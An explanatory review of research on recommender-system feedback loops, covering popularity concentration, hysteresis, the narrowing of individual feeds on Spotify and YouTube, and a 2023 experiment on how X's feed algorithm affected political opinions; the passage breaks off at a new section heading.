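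Salganik and Watts (2009) report that the Gini ranged from 0.28 to 0.42 across the worlds of the first experiment and from 0.45 to 0.56 in the second, so every world with a sorted list was more unequal than any world without one. They found a similar level of inequality in a third experiment, with 2,930 participants who were mostly older and had different musical tastes.

Sorting seems to have mattered more than the counts. In the first experiment, participants who saw counts had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the most popular song, compared with 7 per cent for a song of average popularity. In the second, where songs appeared in a column sorted by popularity, the chances were almost 50 per cent and about 5 per cent. The column layout alone cannot explain the greater concentration, because the independent group saw the same column in random order and its downloads became slightly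 more equal.

Music Lab tested the effect of displaying popularity counts. Everyone in a world saw the same counts, and no learning recommender predicted individual tastes. The counts also showed participants what other people liked, which a recommender need not do. The experiment is strong evidence that popularity can reinforce itself, but it does not show whether personalisation weakens or strengthens this effect.

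It also shows that identical starting conditions can lead to different winners without any sudden jump. The worlds diverged as downloads accumulated, and the Gini coefficient had roughly levelled off by the end of each experiment.

### A recommender that learns from its own results

Unlike Music Lab, a simulation by Zeng, Yeung and colleagues (2015) in *Modeling mutual feedback between users and recommender systems* includes a recommender that learns. They started with real records from MovieLens, a film-rating site (943 users and 1,682 films), and Netflix (1,014 users and 2,049 films). They linked a user to a film if the user had rated it at least three stars out of five.

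At each step, every user drops their oldest link and picks another film, and the recommender then uses the updated record. Zeng and colleagues call this rewiring. Each user keeps the same number of links, and no new users or films are added.

The recommender uses item-based collaborative filtering, the method behind "customers who bought this also bought". It scores a film for a user by adding up the film's similarity to everything in the user's record. The similarity of films a and b is

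s(a, b) = c(a, b) / (k(a)·k(b))^θ

where c(a, b) is the number of users linked to both films, and k(a) and k(b) are the numbers linked to each. The user sees the 20 highest-scoring films and picks one with a probability inversely proportional to its rank. The top film therefore has a 28 per cent chance.

The parameter θ controls how heavily the recommender discounts popularity. Suppose our viewer's record contains a single film with 50 viewers. A hit with 400 viewers has 30 in common with that film, while an obscure film with 10 viewers has 3. At θ = 0 the scores are 30 for the hit and 3 for the obscure film. At θ = 0.5 they are 0.21 and 0.13, so the hit still ranks higher. At θ = 1 they are 0.0015 and 0.006, so the obscure film scores four times as high as the hit.

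Setting θ to 0 favours popular films and setting it to 1 favours rare ones, although one sentence in the paper reverses this. At θ = 1, the formula effectively compares the overlap between two films' audiences with the overlap expected by chance. This helps rare films but makes the recommender less accurate, because three shared viewers may be a coincidence.

Zeng and colleagues ran the simulation until the distribution of popularity settled. When users always followed the recommender, the Gini coefficients were:

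| | Favouring rare films (θ = 1) | Original data | Favouring popular films (θ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 0.31 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Netflix | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

The same kind of recommender can thus make popularity much more or much less equal than it was, depending on θ. The Gini coefficient at which popularity settles barely changes until θ reaches about 0.6, then falls quickly. Cosine similarity, a standard version of the method, has θ = 0.5, so it discounts popularity substantially but still leaves it almost as concentrated as a version with no discount does.

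Recommendations could concentrate popularity even more than if users chose films in proportion to their popularity, because the recommender limits each user to a list of 20 films instead of letting them pick any film. On MovieLens, the 943 lists have 18,860 places, enough to show every film about 11 times, but if the lists overlap heavily, a small number of films will fill most of those places.

Reducing concentration makes recommendations less precise. Zeng and colleagues measured precision as the share of recommended films that matched choices they had hidden from the recommender. Holding the Gini at its original level left precision 17 per cent below the best achievable on MovieLens and 12 per cent below it on Netflix. They measured this before any rewiring, so the figures may not hold after the loop has changed the data.

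### Why concentration is hard to undo

Zeng and colleagues also tested whether a service could reverse the process. They let the system settle into an equal state with θ = 1, then switched θ to 0. Popularity became as concentrated as if the system had never been equal. When they started from a concentrated state and switched θ from 0 to 1, the Gini coefficient fell only part of the way back, which is a case of hysteresis.

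The asymmetry arises because films lose the data needed to recommend them. Once a film loses its last link, it shares no viewers with any other film, so its score is zero whatever the value of θ. If users choose only from recommendations, the film can never regain a link. Zeng and colleagues report that hysteresis also occurs when some choices bypass the recommender, even though such choices can give a lost film new links.

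Films with few viewers are the most vulnerable. When the researchers randomly deleted links before the simulation, even the setting that favours rare films could produce high inequality. Deleting users had a similar effect. Deleting films did not, because each remaining film kept about as many viewers as before. Having more data about a film protects it, but a large catalogue does not help if most of its items have very little data.

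The result probably overstates how permanent the problem is on a real service. Engineers can recommend a film from its description, keep older logs or use exploration to collect new data, and the model includes none of these options. The result still shows that correcting the formula may not be enough if the data it needs no longer exists.

The concentration also builds up gradually. Each step replaces about 1.1 per cent of the MovieLens links, and replacing an average user's whole record takes 88 steps. Even if engineers changed θ overnight, popularity would take dozens of steps to settle. The steep fall beyond θ = 0.6 appears when comparing where the system ends up under different settings. Only the designer changes θ in the model, so it doesn't show whether a loop can cross a threshold by itself.

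### Trends in real catalogues

Zeng and colleagues compared item popularity on Netflix, Amazon and MovieLens in different periods to show that the problem exists outside the simulation. On all three, the most popular items gained share and niche items lost it. The researchers adjusted for the number of active items, but the data are observational and have no comparison group without recommendations.

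Several other things could produce the same trend. A growing service may attract casual viewers who mostly want hits, or its catalogue may add many titles that few people try. Studios may spend more on advertising their biggest films. The service may also redesign its search page or its best-seller lists. The trend is consistent with a feedback loop, but we can't tell from it how much the loop contributed.

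Other observational evidence, by contrast, links recommendations to less concentrated popularity. IPdigIT's *Do recommendation systems make the ‘tail’ longer or shorter?* (2012) describes a study that measured how strongly recommendation links directed attention to products in each category. Over 30 days, categories where the links directed attention more strongly had significantly lower Gini coefficients. This comparison has a similar weakness, since categories with many niche products may differ in other ways that affect both links and sales.

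### What the recommender replaces

In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, Fleder and Hosanagar (2009) use a simple model to show when a recommender can change which of two products, A and B, sells more. Without recommendations, a share p of purchases would go to A. The recommender always suggests the product that has sold more so far, choosing at random if they are tied, and each customer accepts the suggestion with probability r.

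A's long-run share is p(1 − r) + r if A stays ahead and p(1 − r) if B does, where p is the share of customers who would choose A unaided and r is the share of recommendations they accept. B can therefore keep the lead permanently only if p(1 − r) is below one half. If 90 per cent of customers would choose A unaided, B can do so only if they accept more than 44 per cent of recommendations.

When the two products are closer in appeal, early luck can decide which one sells more. With p = 0.55 and r = 0.75, A ends up with either 89 or 14 per cent of sales. Fleder and Hosanagar's formula gives B a 48 per cent chance of outselling A, even though most customers would have chosen A without recommendations. This value of r is probably far too high for most shops. Sharma and colleagues' estimate for Amazon implies that recommendation links caused at most about 8 per cent of visits to product pages.

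Fleder and Hosanagar then built a more realistic simulation with 50 customers and 50 products. Customers initially know only some of the products. A recommendation makes a customer permanently aware of a product and temporarily more likely to buy it. Over 1,000 simulated markets, the average Gini was 0.72 without recommendations and 0.81 with a standard collaborative filter. A version that discounted popular products still raised the average to 0.74.

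Whether a collaborative filter makes sales more or less equal depends on what it replaces. The Gini was 0.85 when customers saw a list of the five best-selling products, so replacing that list with the filter would make sales more equal, although adding the filter to a page with no suggestions would make them less equal. When recommendations only told customers that products existed, without otherwise persuading them to buy, the standard filter raised the Gini by just 1.4 per cent and the discounted version lowered it by the same amount.

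Customers may not notice the concentration because their own purchases can become more varied. In the discounted version, the average customer bought 1.83 different products, up from 1.67 without recommendations, because the recommender introduced customers to new products. But it introduced many of them to the same ones, so total sales became more concentrated. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) reports the same combination in a simulation based on Amazon purchases.

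### A field experiment with real shoppers

*How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) provides the best causal evidence from a real shop. It analyses a two-week experiment in August 2013 on the Canadian website of one of North America's five largest retailers, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About 77 per cent of the users saw no recommendations. The rest saw recommendations based on which products people had either viewed together or bought together.

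Both recommenders made sales more concentrated than in the control group, and the differences in Gini coefficient were significant at p < 0.001. The effect was larger for the recommender based on purchases. Lee and Hosanagar calculated these coefficients across narrow product categories, but found the same pattern for individual products.

Users who saw recommendations bought about 5 per cent more items than the control group, and sales of niche products rose in absolute terms. The niche products' share fell because popular products gained more. For a small producer who cares about income, this is a much better result than one would infer from the Gini coefficient.

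The experiment supports the claim that ordinary recommenders concentrate sales, but it provides little evidence on whether the concentration keeps growing. The shop retrained the recommenders every three days, so the two-week experiment allowed only four or five updates. The recommenders also used data from the whole website, including the large majority of users who saw no recommendations. The results therefore mostly reflect the direct effect of recommendations on shoppers, as the new purchases had little time to influence later recommendations.

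### Does retraining make people more alike?

Chaney and colleagues tested the effect of repeated retraining more directly by simulating communities of 100 users and measuring how much pairs of users' histories overlapped. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of items both users have consumed divided by the number that at least one of them has consumed. If two people have each watched ten films and have five in common, the index is 5/15, or 0.33.

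People with similar tastes should watch some of the same films, so overlap by itself is not a problem. The researchers compared each recommender with an ideal one based on every user's true preferences, to see whether real methods made users' viewing more alike than their tastes justified.

When a recommender was trained only once, users at first became slightly more alike than the ideal, then returned to the ideal level. When it was retrained at every step, every method except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal, and the excess kept growing without making users any better off. Recommending the most popular items increased similarity the most across the whole population. Users who gained less from the recommendations tended to have become more similar to their nearest neighbours.

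The comparison does not fully isolate the effect of retraining. The recommender that trained once first collected 50 rounds of data without recommendations, then influenced users for 50 rounds. The one that retrained collected only 10 rounds of such data and influenced users for 90. Some of the extra similarity may come from starting with less data or from longer exposure. The steady growth in similarity within the retraining runs is more convincing evidence, and it looks like gradual drift.

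Chaney and colleagues also tried giving some observations more weight than others to correct for the recommender's influence. In a preliminary test, this made users less alike and gave them better recommendations. Few researchers have checked whether such remedies keep working as the loop continues. Of the 347 papers Stoecker and colleagues screened, only 24 tested a correction for bias in a simulation with repeated rounds or on a live service.

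### Popularity as information about quality

However, popular items are often popular because they are good. New visitors to Music Lab knew nothing about the 48 songs, and the download counts were a reasonable guide to which were worth hearing. A recommender that ignored popularity would lose this information and show people many films that few of them would enjoy.

Krumme and colleagues found some support for this view when they reanalysed the Music Lab data. They separated the decision to listen to a song from the decision to download it after listening, and argued that other people's choices affected only the decision to listen. Part of their evidence is weak, because they showed that a song's initial appeal and its download rate were unrelated in the group that never saw counts. But their simulation held each song's download rate fixed and still reproduced the inequality and unpredictability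 of both experiments fairly closely.

If they are right, popularity should become a better guide to quality as the market grows. In their simulation of the second experiment, listeners downloaded about 39 songs per 100 listens after 2,500 listens, but 51 per 100 after 100,000, because they were increasingly trying the better songs. The market also became more concentrated, with the Gini coefficient rising from 0.52 to 0.69, but some of the concentration was useful in this case.

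But which songs succeeded still varied between parallel markets. Unpredictability fell only from 0.012 to 0.0083 over the same period, while it almost disappeared in markets without download counts. Popularity can therefore be informative on average and still keep a good song obscure after a slow start. Salganik and Watts explain that the counts give each person useful information, but when people act on them, their choices add less new information for those who come later.

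In *Leading the Herd Astray*, the researchers reversed the songs' true order of popularity and showed the false ranking to participants in another online music market, which had 12,207 participants in all. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. The participants were responding to the ranking itself, even though it placed the less popular songs higher.

How much people rely on popularity depends partly on how hard it is to judge for themselves. In *Songs of a Future Past*, participants bought songs with real money and had plenty of time to listen first. Download counts, star ratings and recommendations had no influence on what they bought. When the researchers made the songs slightly harder to explore, inequality between songs appeared. On a service with thousands of films, nobody can sample more than a small part of the catalogue, so popularity probably has more influence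 there.

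## Whether an individual's feed narrows over time

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether recommendations narrow what each person consumes. In Lee and Hosanagar's retail experiment, recommendations left the variety of each shopper's purchases unchanged or slightly greater. On Spotify, personalised podcast recommendations reduced the variety of what each listener played by about 11 per cent. Some of the conflict arises because researchers can either compare people who follow a recommender with people who ignore it, or track the same people over time. These two comparisons can give opposite answers even with the same data.

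### One simulation, two answers

Barlacchi and colleagues got both answers from one simulation. They started from the real records of 1,021 Amazon shoppers and 366 listeners on Last.fm, a site that logs the music its members play, and simulated two further years of choices. On each simulated day, a user picks as many items as the real person did on that date. Users choose from 1,448 items on Amazon (apparently product categories, such as coffee) and 9,254 artists on Last.fm.

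For each pick, the user either takes something from a list of 20 recommendations or chooses independently. The researchers set the probability of taking a recommendation, called the adoption rate, at 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100 per cent. After each simulated month, they retrained the recommender on the choices made so far. They compared eight recommenders, from a simple method that matches items bought by the same people to neural networks that also use details such as age and product category. They ran each combination five times.

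Narrowing was measured with a Gini coefficient, calculated for each user across the items that user had consumed. A higher value means that a few items make up a larger share of the user's consumption.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users who more often followed recommendations had spread their listening much more evenly, under all eight recommenders. On Amazon the differences were mild. As adoption rose, some recommenders made purchases steadily more even, while others made them slightly less even at intermediate rates. On their own, these end states suggest that recommendations mostly broaden individual consumption. The group's earlier paper on Amazon alone, *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, concluded the same.

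But when the researchers followed each adoption rate over time, they found that individual diversity kept falling. The average Gini rose throughout the 24 months at every rate and under every recommender. Both results can hold. As a hypothetical example, suppose the Gini of a shopper who ignores recommendations rises from 0.30 to 0.45, and that of a shopper who always follows them rises from 0.20 to 0.35. The follower ends up with more varied purchases, but both shoppers' purchases have narrowed by the same amount.

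Barlacchi and colleagues describe the shape of the decline but give no figure for its size. It was almost linear on Amazon, while on Last.fm it was fastest at the start and then levelled off. They report no jump on either, so the average drifted gradually. However, an average can hide sudden changes in individual behaviour. If each shopper switched abruptly to a narrow routine, but in a different month, the average over a thousand shoppers would still decline smoothly.

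### Is the recommender causing the decline?

Barlacchi and colleagues attribute the decline in diversity to the feedback loop, but diversity also fell when the adoption rate was zero. Nobody was taking recommendations at that rate, so the recommender cannot have narrowed users' consumption.

One possible cause of narrowing is habit, which can create a feedback loop without a recommender. Simulated users who choose independently pick partly from their past favourites, so those tend to remain favourites.

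The measure itself may also contribute. The paper calculates the Gini from a user's whole history, and a longer history can produce a higher Gini even if the user's habits have not changed. Suppose a shopper always spends half her purchases on coffee and divides the rest equally among ten other products. After she has bought one coffee and one soap, her Gini is 0. After 200 purchases, she has bought coffee 100 times and each of the other products 10 times, and her Gini is 0.41. This effect would level off sooner for people who make many choices, which may be why the Last.fm curve flattens and the Amazon curve does not. Calculating the Gini from each user's latest 50 choices would largely remove the problem.

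When comparing adoption rates, a lower Gini coefficient does not necessarily mean that a user has discovered anything new. The recommender SpectralCF, for example, made individual listening on Last.fm more even but hardly changed how many people listened to each artist. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that it mostly shifted listening among artists that users already played.

The simulation is therefore good evidence that end states can be misleading, but it does not show that retraining narrows an individual's feed, because the decline was about as steep at zero adoption as at high adoption rates.

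### MovieLens: narrowing with and without recommendations

Real users of MovieLens, the film-rating site, also seem to narrow the range of films they rate over time, even without a recommender. Nguyen and colleagues at the University of Minnesota (2014) divided each user's history into blocks of ten ratings and used descriptive tags to measure how similar the films in each block were. They discarded the first 15 ratings, which MovieLens requests to learn a new user's tastes, and ratings from the next three months, when many people rate films they saw before joining.

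They then compared a "following" group, who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, with an "ignoring" group, who never took any. The films that MovieLens recommended became more alike over time, although *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), the full paper, describes this narrowing as slight. The films that users rated also became more alike, but less so in the "following" group. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that the data covered 17 years and that Nguyen's explanation was that people are reluctant to risk an unfamiliar film.

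In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (2019), Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar simulated users who generalise from what they have tried. Someone who enjoys a heist film expects to enjoy other heist films but is less sure about documentaries, so she drifts towards heist films even without recommendations. Recommendations give her information about films she has not tried, which makes some of them worth the risk. In the simulation, recommendations reduced this narrowing but made users more alike. In the simulations in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024), standard recommenders mainly changed how much users differed from one another and had little effect on the variety within one person's consumption.

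Users chose whether to follow recommendations, which weakens the MovieLens result. People who enjoy exploring may be more willing to try what the site suggests, and their viewing might have narrowed less anyway. The study also left out everyone who took recommendations in some blocks but fewer than half. Still, the result is a reason for caution about evidence that a feed has narrowed since someone joined, because we should expect some narrowing as people find out what they like.

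### Spotify: who listens narrowly, and when

Observational data from Spotify seems to suggest the opposite. *Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 100 million paying users, who played songs about 70 billion times in 28 days of July 2019. Its measure of diversity accounts for how similar the songs are, whereas a Gini coefficient would rate someone who splits her time between two Beatles songs as exactly as diverse as someone who splits it between a funk song and a Gregorian chant.

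Spotify represents each song as a list of 40 numbers, learned from which songs people put in the same playlists. The researchers averaged the lists for everything a user played, weighted by the number of plays, and calculated how closely each song pointed in the same direction as the average. The score is the mean of these similarities:

GS = (1/W) Σⱼ wⱼ cos(sⱼ, μ)

where wⱼ is the number of times the user played song j, W is her total number of plays, sⱼ is the song's list of numbers and μ is the average. A higher score means narrower listening. If a user plays two songs equally often and they lie at right angles, the score is 0.71. If they are only 20 degrees apart, it is 0.98.

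Anderson and colleagues calculated one diversity score for music users chose themselves, through searches and their own collections, and another for music Spotify chose, through personalised playlists and radio. For the vast majority of users, the music they chose themselves was more diverse. Users whose listening became more diverse over the following year tended to move away from music Spotify chose.

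Neither result shows that recommendations narrow taste. The researchers acknowledge that people may turn to a playlist when they want more of the same and search when they want something different. They also count playlists curated by editors as music chosen by Spotify. *Follow the guides* (2021), a study of streaming histories, sorts users into four types and finds that algorithmic and editorial recommendations can have opposite effects on diversity, depending on the type of user. It also finds that French radio repeated songs more than most streaming listeners did but often played more songs by less popular artists.

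Anderson and colleagues also followed users from July 2018 to July 2019 and found that the diversity of their listening was fairly stable. The correlation between a user's scores in different months was 0.72 after one month and 0.56 after a year. These correlations make it unlikely that most users' diversity changed in large, unpredictable jumps. They are weaker evidence against gradual narrowing, because a correlation depends on users' positions relative to one another and would not change if everyone narrowed by the same amount.

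A study that follows only the people who stay on Spotify could also miss some whose listening narrowed before they left. Among the least active users, those with the narrowest tastes left at a rate 30 percentage points above the overall average, while those with the broadest left at a rate 5 points above it. If narrowness makes people leave, Spotify has a commercial reason to avoid narrow feeds, but we can't tell from these data whether it does.

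### A randomised test with podcasts

Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, avoided self-selection by randomly assigning people to one of two kinds of recommendations. For two weeks in spring 2019, 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries, none of whom had ever played a podcast on the service, saw a shelf of ten "Podcasts to Try". In the treatment group, a neural network chose the ten based on each person's music history and demographic details. In the control group, subscribers saw the ten podcasts most popular among people of their age band, gender and country.

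Personalisation increased the number of podcast streams per user by 29 per cent. To measure individual diversity, the researchers divided each person's streams among 13 categories, such as comedy and true crime, and calculated the Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s·ln(s)

where s is the share of streams in each category. Someone who plays only comedy has an entropy of 0, and someone who divides her listening equally between two categories has 0.69. Among people who played at least one podcast, the average was 11.5 per cent lower in the treatment group.

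That comparison could be misleading, because personalisation also led more people to start listening, and the newcomers may have had narrower habits. Holtz and colleagues estimated the effect on people who would have played a podcast in either group, and found almost the same fall, 11.3 per cent. Across all users, however, average entropy was 21 per cent higher in the treatment group. Someone who plays nothing has an entropy of 0, so any treatment that attracts new listeners appears to increase diversity by this measure.

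With personalisation, individuals' listening became narrower, but listeners became more different from one another. The distance between each listener's mix of categories and the group's average mix rose by about 6 per cent. Aridor and colleagues' simulation produced the opposite pattern.

The difference in control groups largely explains the contrast with the Canadian retail experiment. The control group there saw no recommendations, so recommendations could introduce the other shoppers to products they would not have found. Both Spotify groups saw recommendations, and a list of general hits probably covers more categories than a list matched to one person's tastes. The experiments also measured different things, since a shopper can buy more distinct products without buying more kinds of product.

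The effect extended slightly beyond the shelf. Entropy was 17.7 per cent lower for podcasts people played from the home page, where the shelf appeared, and 3.3 per cent lower for those they played from elsewhere in the app. Holtz and colleagues suggest that exposure may have changed what people looked for. A simpler possibility is that some people found a podcast on the shelf and later played the next episode from their library.

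After the experiment ended, the differences shrank quickly, and some disappeared. If other parts of Spotify had adapted to the new listening and strongly reinforced it, the differences should have lasted longer. This suggests a loop gain below one in this case, but the experiment gave feedback little chance to build up. The shelf's recommendations were fixed in advance, so people's responses did not change them, and the shelf disappeared as soon as a person played or followed any podcast. The experiment therefore measured how personalisation affected a newcomer's first choices, not the effect of repeated retraining.

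### Partisan videos on YouTube

Narrowing causes more concern when the subject is politics. The usual fear about YouTube is that its recommendations lead viewers to ever more extreme videos. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using the viewing records of 125 people from a large American panel. They deliberately chose many heavy viewers of far-right channels because such viewers are rare. Only about 1 per cent of the histories in their sample fell into the far-right group.

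For each person, four bots started with the same history of 60 videos from that person's record. One bot then copied the person's next 60 choices. The other three followed the recommendations, either always playing the top sidebar video or choosing at random from the sidebar or the home page. The researchers scored each video by the political leaning of its channel.

On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the real person. The difference was small for centrist viewers and larger for people who watched more far-right content. It did not grow or shrink over the 60 videos, so there was no sign of a gradual slide towards extremes. The researchers also looked at people who had just watched several far-right videos in quick succession, which might have triggered a sudden response. The recommendations after these bursts were also more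 moderate than what the person went on to watch.

This is strong evidence that YouTube's recommender did not typically lead partisan viewers to more partisan videos in early 2023. It doesn't settle whether feeds narrow, because a feed that showed only centrist news would score as moderate without being varied. The comparison also treats the real person's viewing as a measure of her own preferences, although earlier recommendations may have helped form them. YouTube also changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so the result may not apply to earlier years.

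### How quickly a recommender forgets

To test whether a viewer can broaden a narrowed feed, Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots watch 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switch to a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations were indistinguishable from those a centrist would get. The home page also became neutral on average after about 30 videos, but it was still showing a few far-right videos when the test ended, 90 videos after the switch.

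Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar just as quickly for bots that had watched 120 of them as for bots that had watched 30, but the home page took longer to adjust. This looks like a lag rather than hysteresis, because the home page was still moving back towards the centre. Both tests compressed months of viewing into two or three days, so they measure how many videos a user would have to watch before the recommendations adjust, but not how many weeks that would take.

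Past viewing may influence the sidebar for longer than it seems to. YouTube chooses sidebar videos partly to match the one playing, so when a bot switches to centrist videos, the sidebar would change somewhat even if YouTube still took the bot's whole history into account. The home page has no current video to match, so its slower recovery is probably the better guide to how long past viewing affects recommendations.

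In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) tested whether watching debunking videos could reverse a misinformation filter bubble. In March 2021, they had ten bots for each of five topics watch 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it.

Bubbles were surprisingly rare. Watching videos that promoted a conspiracy theory significantly worsened the sidebar recommendations for only two of the five topics, the 9/11 attacks and vaccines. For 9/11, the share of recommended videos that promoted the theory rose from 14 to 43 per cent, then fell to 13 per cent after the bots watched debunking videos. The vaccine recommendations also improved significantly after the bots switched to debunking videos. For theories about a flat Earth and about aircraft trails, the recommendations ended up better than at the start, although the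 promoting videos had not made them significantly worse. The moon landing recommendations did not change significantly at any stage.

The return to 13 per cent is encouraging, but the test does not rule out hysteresis. Tomlein and colleagues pushed just as hard in the opposite direction instead of stopping and waiting, which could move a system out of a state it would otherwise have stayed in. Few real viewers who believe a conspiracy theory would watch 40 videos against it. The researchers also compared recommendations beside promoting videos with recommendations beside debunking ones, so some of the improvement may again reflect the video on the screen.

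*Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (2020), a simulation using MovieLens data, had less hopeful results. It found that users had difficulty escaping a narrow set of recommendations by changing only their own ratings. One plausible reason is that collaborative filtering also depends on other people's ratings, which a single user cannot change. YouTube can respond to many more signals than a film-rating site, including what someone watched a minute ago, which may explain why its sidebar recovered faster.

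Forgetting may also work differently on short-video feeds, where the service chooses the next video and learns from how long the user watches. In the 2025 audit of YouTube Shorts, even small differences in watch time had lasting effects. A viewer who wants to stop seeing a subject may therefore have to swipe away quickly, because pausing in irritation can be recorded as interest.

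## Whether feeds change opinions and the accounts people follow

The effect of a bot's far-right viewing on YouTube's sidebar recommendations seemed to disappear within about 30 videos. A recommended post may have a longer effect on a person if it changes their opinion or leads them to follow its author. Testing this requires real people, and the most informative experiment so far took place on X, formerly Twitter.

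### Switching the algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The default, algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from accounts they did not follow. The chronological feed showed only posts from followed accounts, newest first. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited active users in the United States, randomly assigned each person to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it. The experiment ran for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed a second survey at the end.

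Before the experiment, 76 per cent of these people had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The random assignment made about half of each group switch and left the rest where they were, which produced four groups:

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to algorithmic | Began algorithmic, stayed | Began algorithmic, switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
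| Shares Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Holds a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

The first row is an average score out of 100, and the others are percentages of people. The last row covers only the 2,387 participants who let the researchers see whom they followed.

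Among people who began on the chronological feed, turning on the algorithm raised the priority they gave to Republican issues, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 percentage points. It also raised the share who found the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points, and the share who followed a conservative account by 3.7 points. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index, which moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (p = 0.004).

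Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Switching it on or off did not change which party people identified with or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own party and towards the other. University of St. Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a summary from one of the researchers' universities, suggests that such identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

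The shift in opinion came mostly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. Democrats' opinions barely changed, even though the algorithm increased the conservative share of the political posts they saw from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. For Republicans and independents, that share rose only from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent. So a bigger change in exposure did not produce a bigger change in opinion, presumably because Democrats were less receptive to what they saw.

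### How a follow outlasts a recommendation

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts they would see on each feed, to find out what the algorithm changed. News organisations wrote 26.7 per cent of the posts on the chronological feeds but only 11.3 per cent on the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3 per cent compared with 21.5). They also had a larger share of conservative posts (17.1 per cent compared with 14.6) and a slightly larger share of liberal posts (33.0 per cent compared with 32.0).

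Some people then followed the conservative activists they had discovered. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these activists' posts would stay in the feed even if the user switched the algorithm off.

The researchers could check this because the extension also recorded the chronological feed of people who were using the algorithmic one. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm had 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had not switched. There was no such difference before the experiment, so the algorithm had also changed the feed that it does not rank.

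This would explain why switching the algorithm off had so little effect. People who had used it for a long time had presumably already followed the accounts they liked. When they moved to the chronological feed, they saw more news and fewer posts from liberal activists, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly, so they had little reason to return to their earlier opinions.

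New follows are a plausible explanation, but the numbers fit it only loosely. About four more people in 100 followed a conservative account, while between five and seven in 100 gave a different answer about Trump or Zelensky. New follows could account for all of this only if nearly every new follower changed their mind and some existing followers did too. The estimates are too imprecise to rule that out. But people also tend to keep an opinion once they have formed it, and this alone would produce the same result. According to the university's summary, the asymmetry was very surprising at first, so the explanation probably came after the result.

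### Whether this is hysteresis

Zeng and colleagues demonstrated hysteresis in a simulation of film popularity. To demonstrate it on X, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for some people and later switch it off for the same people. Gauthier and colleagues instead inferred persistence by comparing two groups who had chosen different feeds before the experiment began.

People on the chronological feed were slightly older than those in the other group, and more likely to have a degree and to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted each group to resemble the other. However, they acknowledge that something they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a change.

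Another difficulty is that the algorithmic feed was the default, so many people on the chronological feed had probably used the algorithm before leaving it. If that early exposure had a lasting effect, they should already have shown it, and a second exposure should have had less effect. One possible answer is that the algorithm had changed since they left, as Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before.

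The group that began on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other, so its null result is fairly precise. Switching the algorithmic feed off moved people by 0.017 standard deviations on the combined index, with a 95 per cent interval from roughly −0.03 to 0.06. This rules out anything close to a full reversal of the 0.12 shift.

A significant effect in one group and a non-significant effect in another do not prove that the two effects differ. For the combined index, the published estimates imply a difference of about 0.14 standard deviations, nearly three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The evidence is weaker for single questions. The algorithm's apparent effect on views of the Trump investigations was 5.5 points in one group and 1.0 in the other, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The p-values for the main results for switching the algorithm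 on cluster just above 0.02, and the effects could be as small as half a point or as large as ten, so the direction of the shift is more certain than its size.

Even if the effect persisted for seven weeks, it could still be fading slowly. Suppose people unfollow 2 per cent of the accounts they found through the algorithm each week. They would have dropped only 13 per cent after seven weeks, which an experiment of this size could not detect, but about 65 per cent after a year. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense University of Madrid notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that nobody knows whether the effect lasts, grows or fades in the long term.

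In the table, people who had switched to the algorithmic feed gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along. If each month of exposure pushed opinions further, the long-term users' opinions should have shifted much more. This hints at a limited shift that levels off rather than a runaway loop, though the comparison again depends on the two groups being similar. With only one survey before and one after, the data cannot show whether individuals changed gradually or all at once.

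Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment yet, and the one summer it covered on X may not be typical. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a simulation in which a chronological feed reduced engagement on average but increased it in about a third of the months.

### Why switching an algorithm off may reveal little

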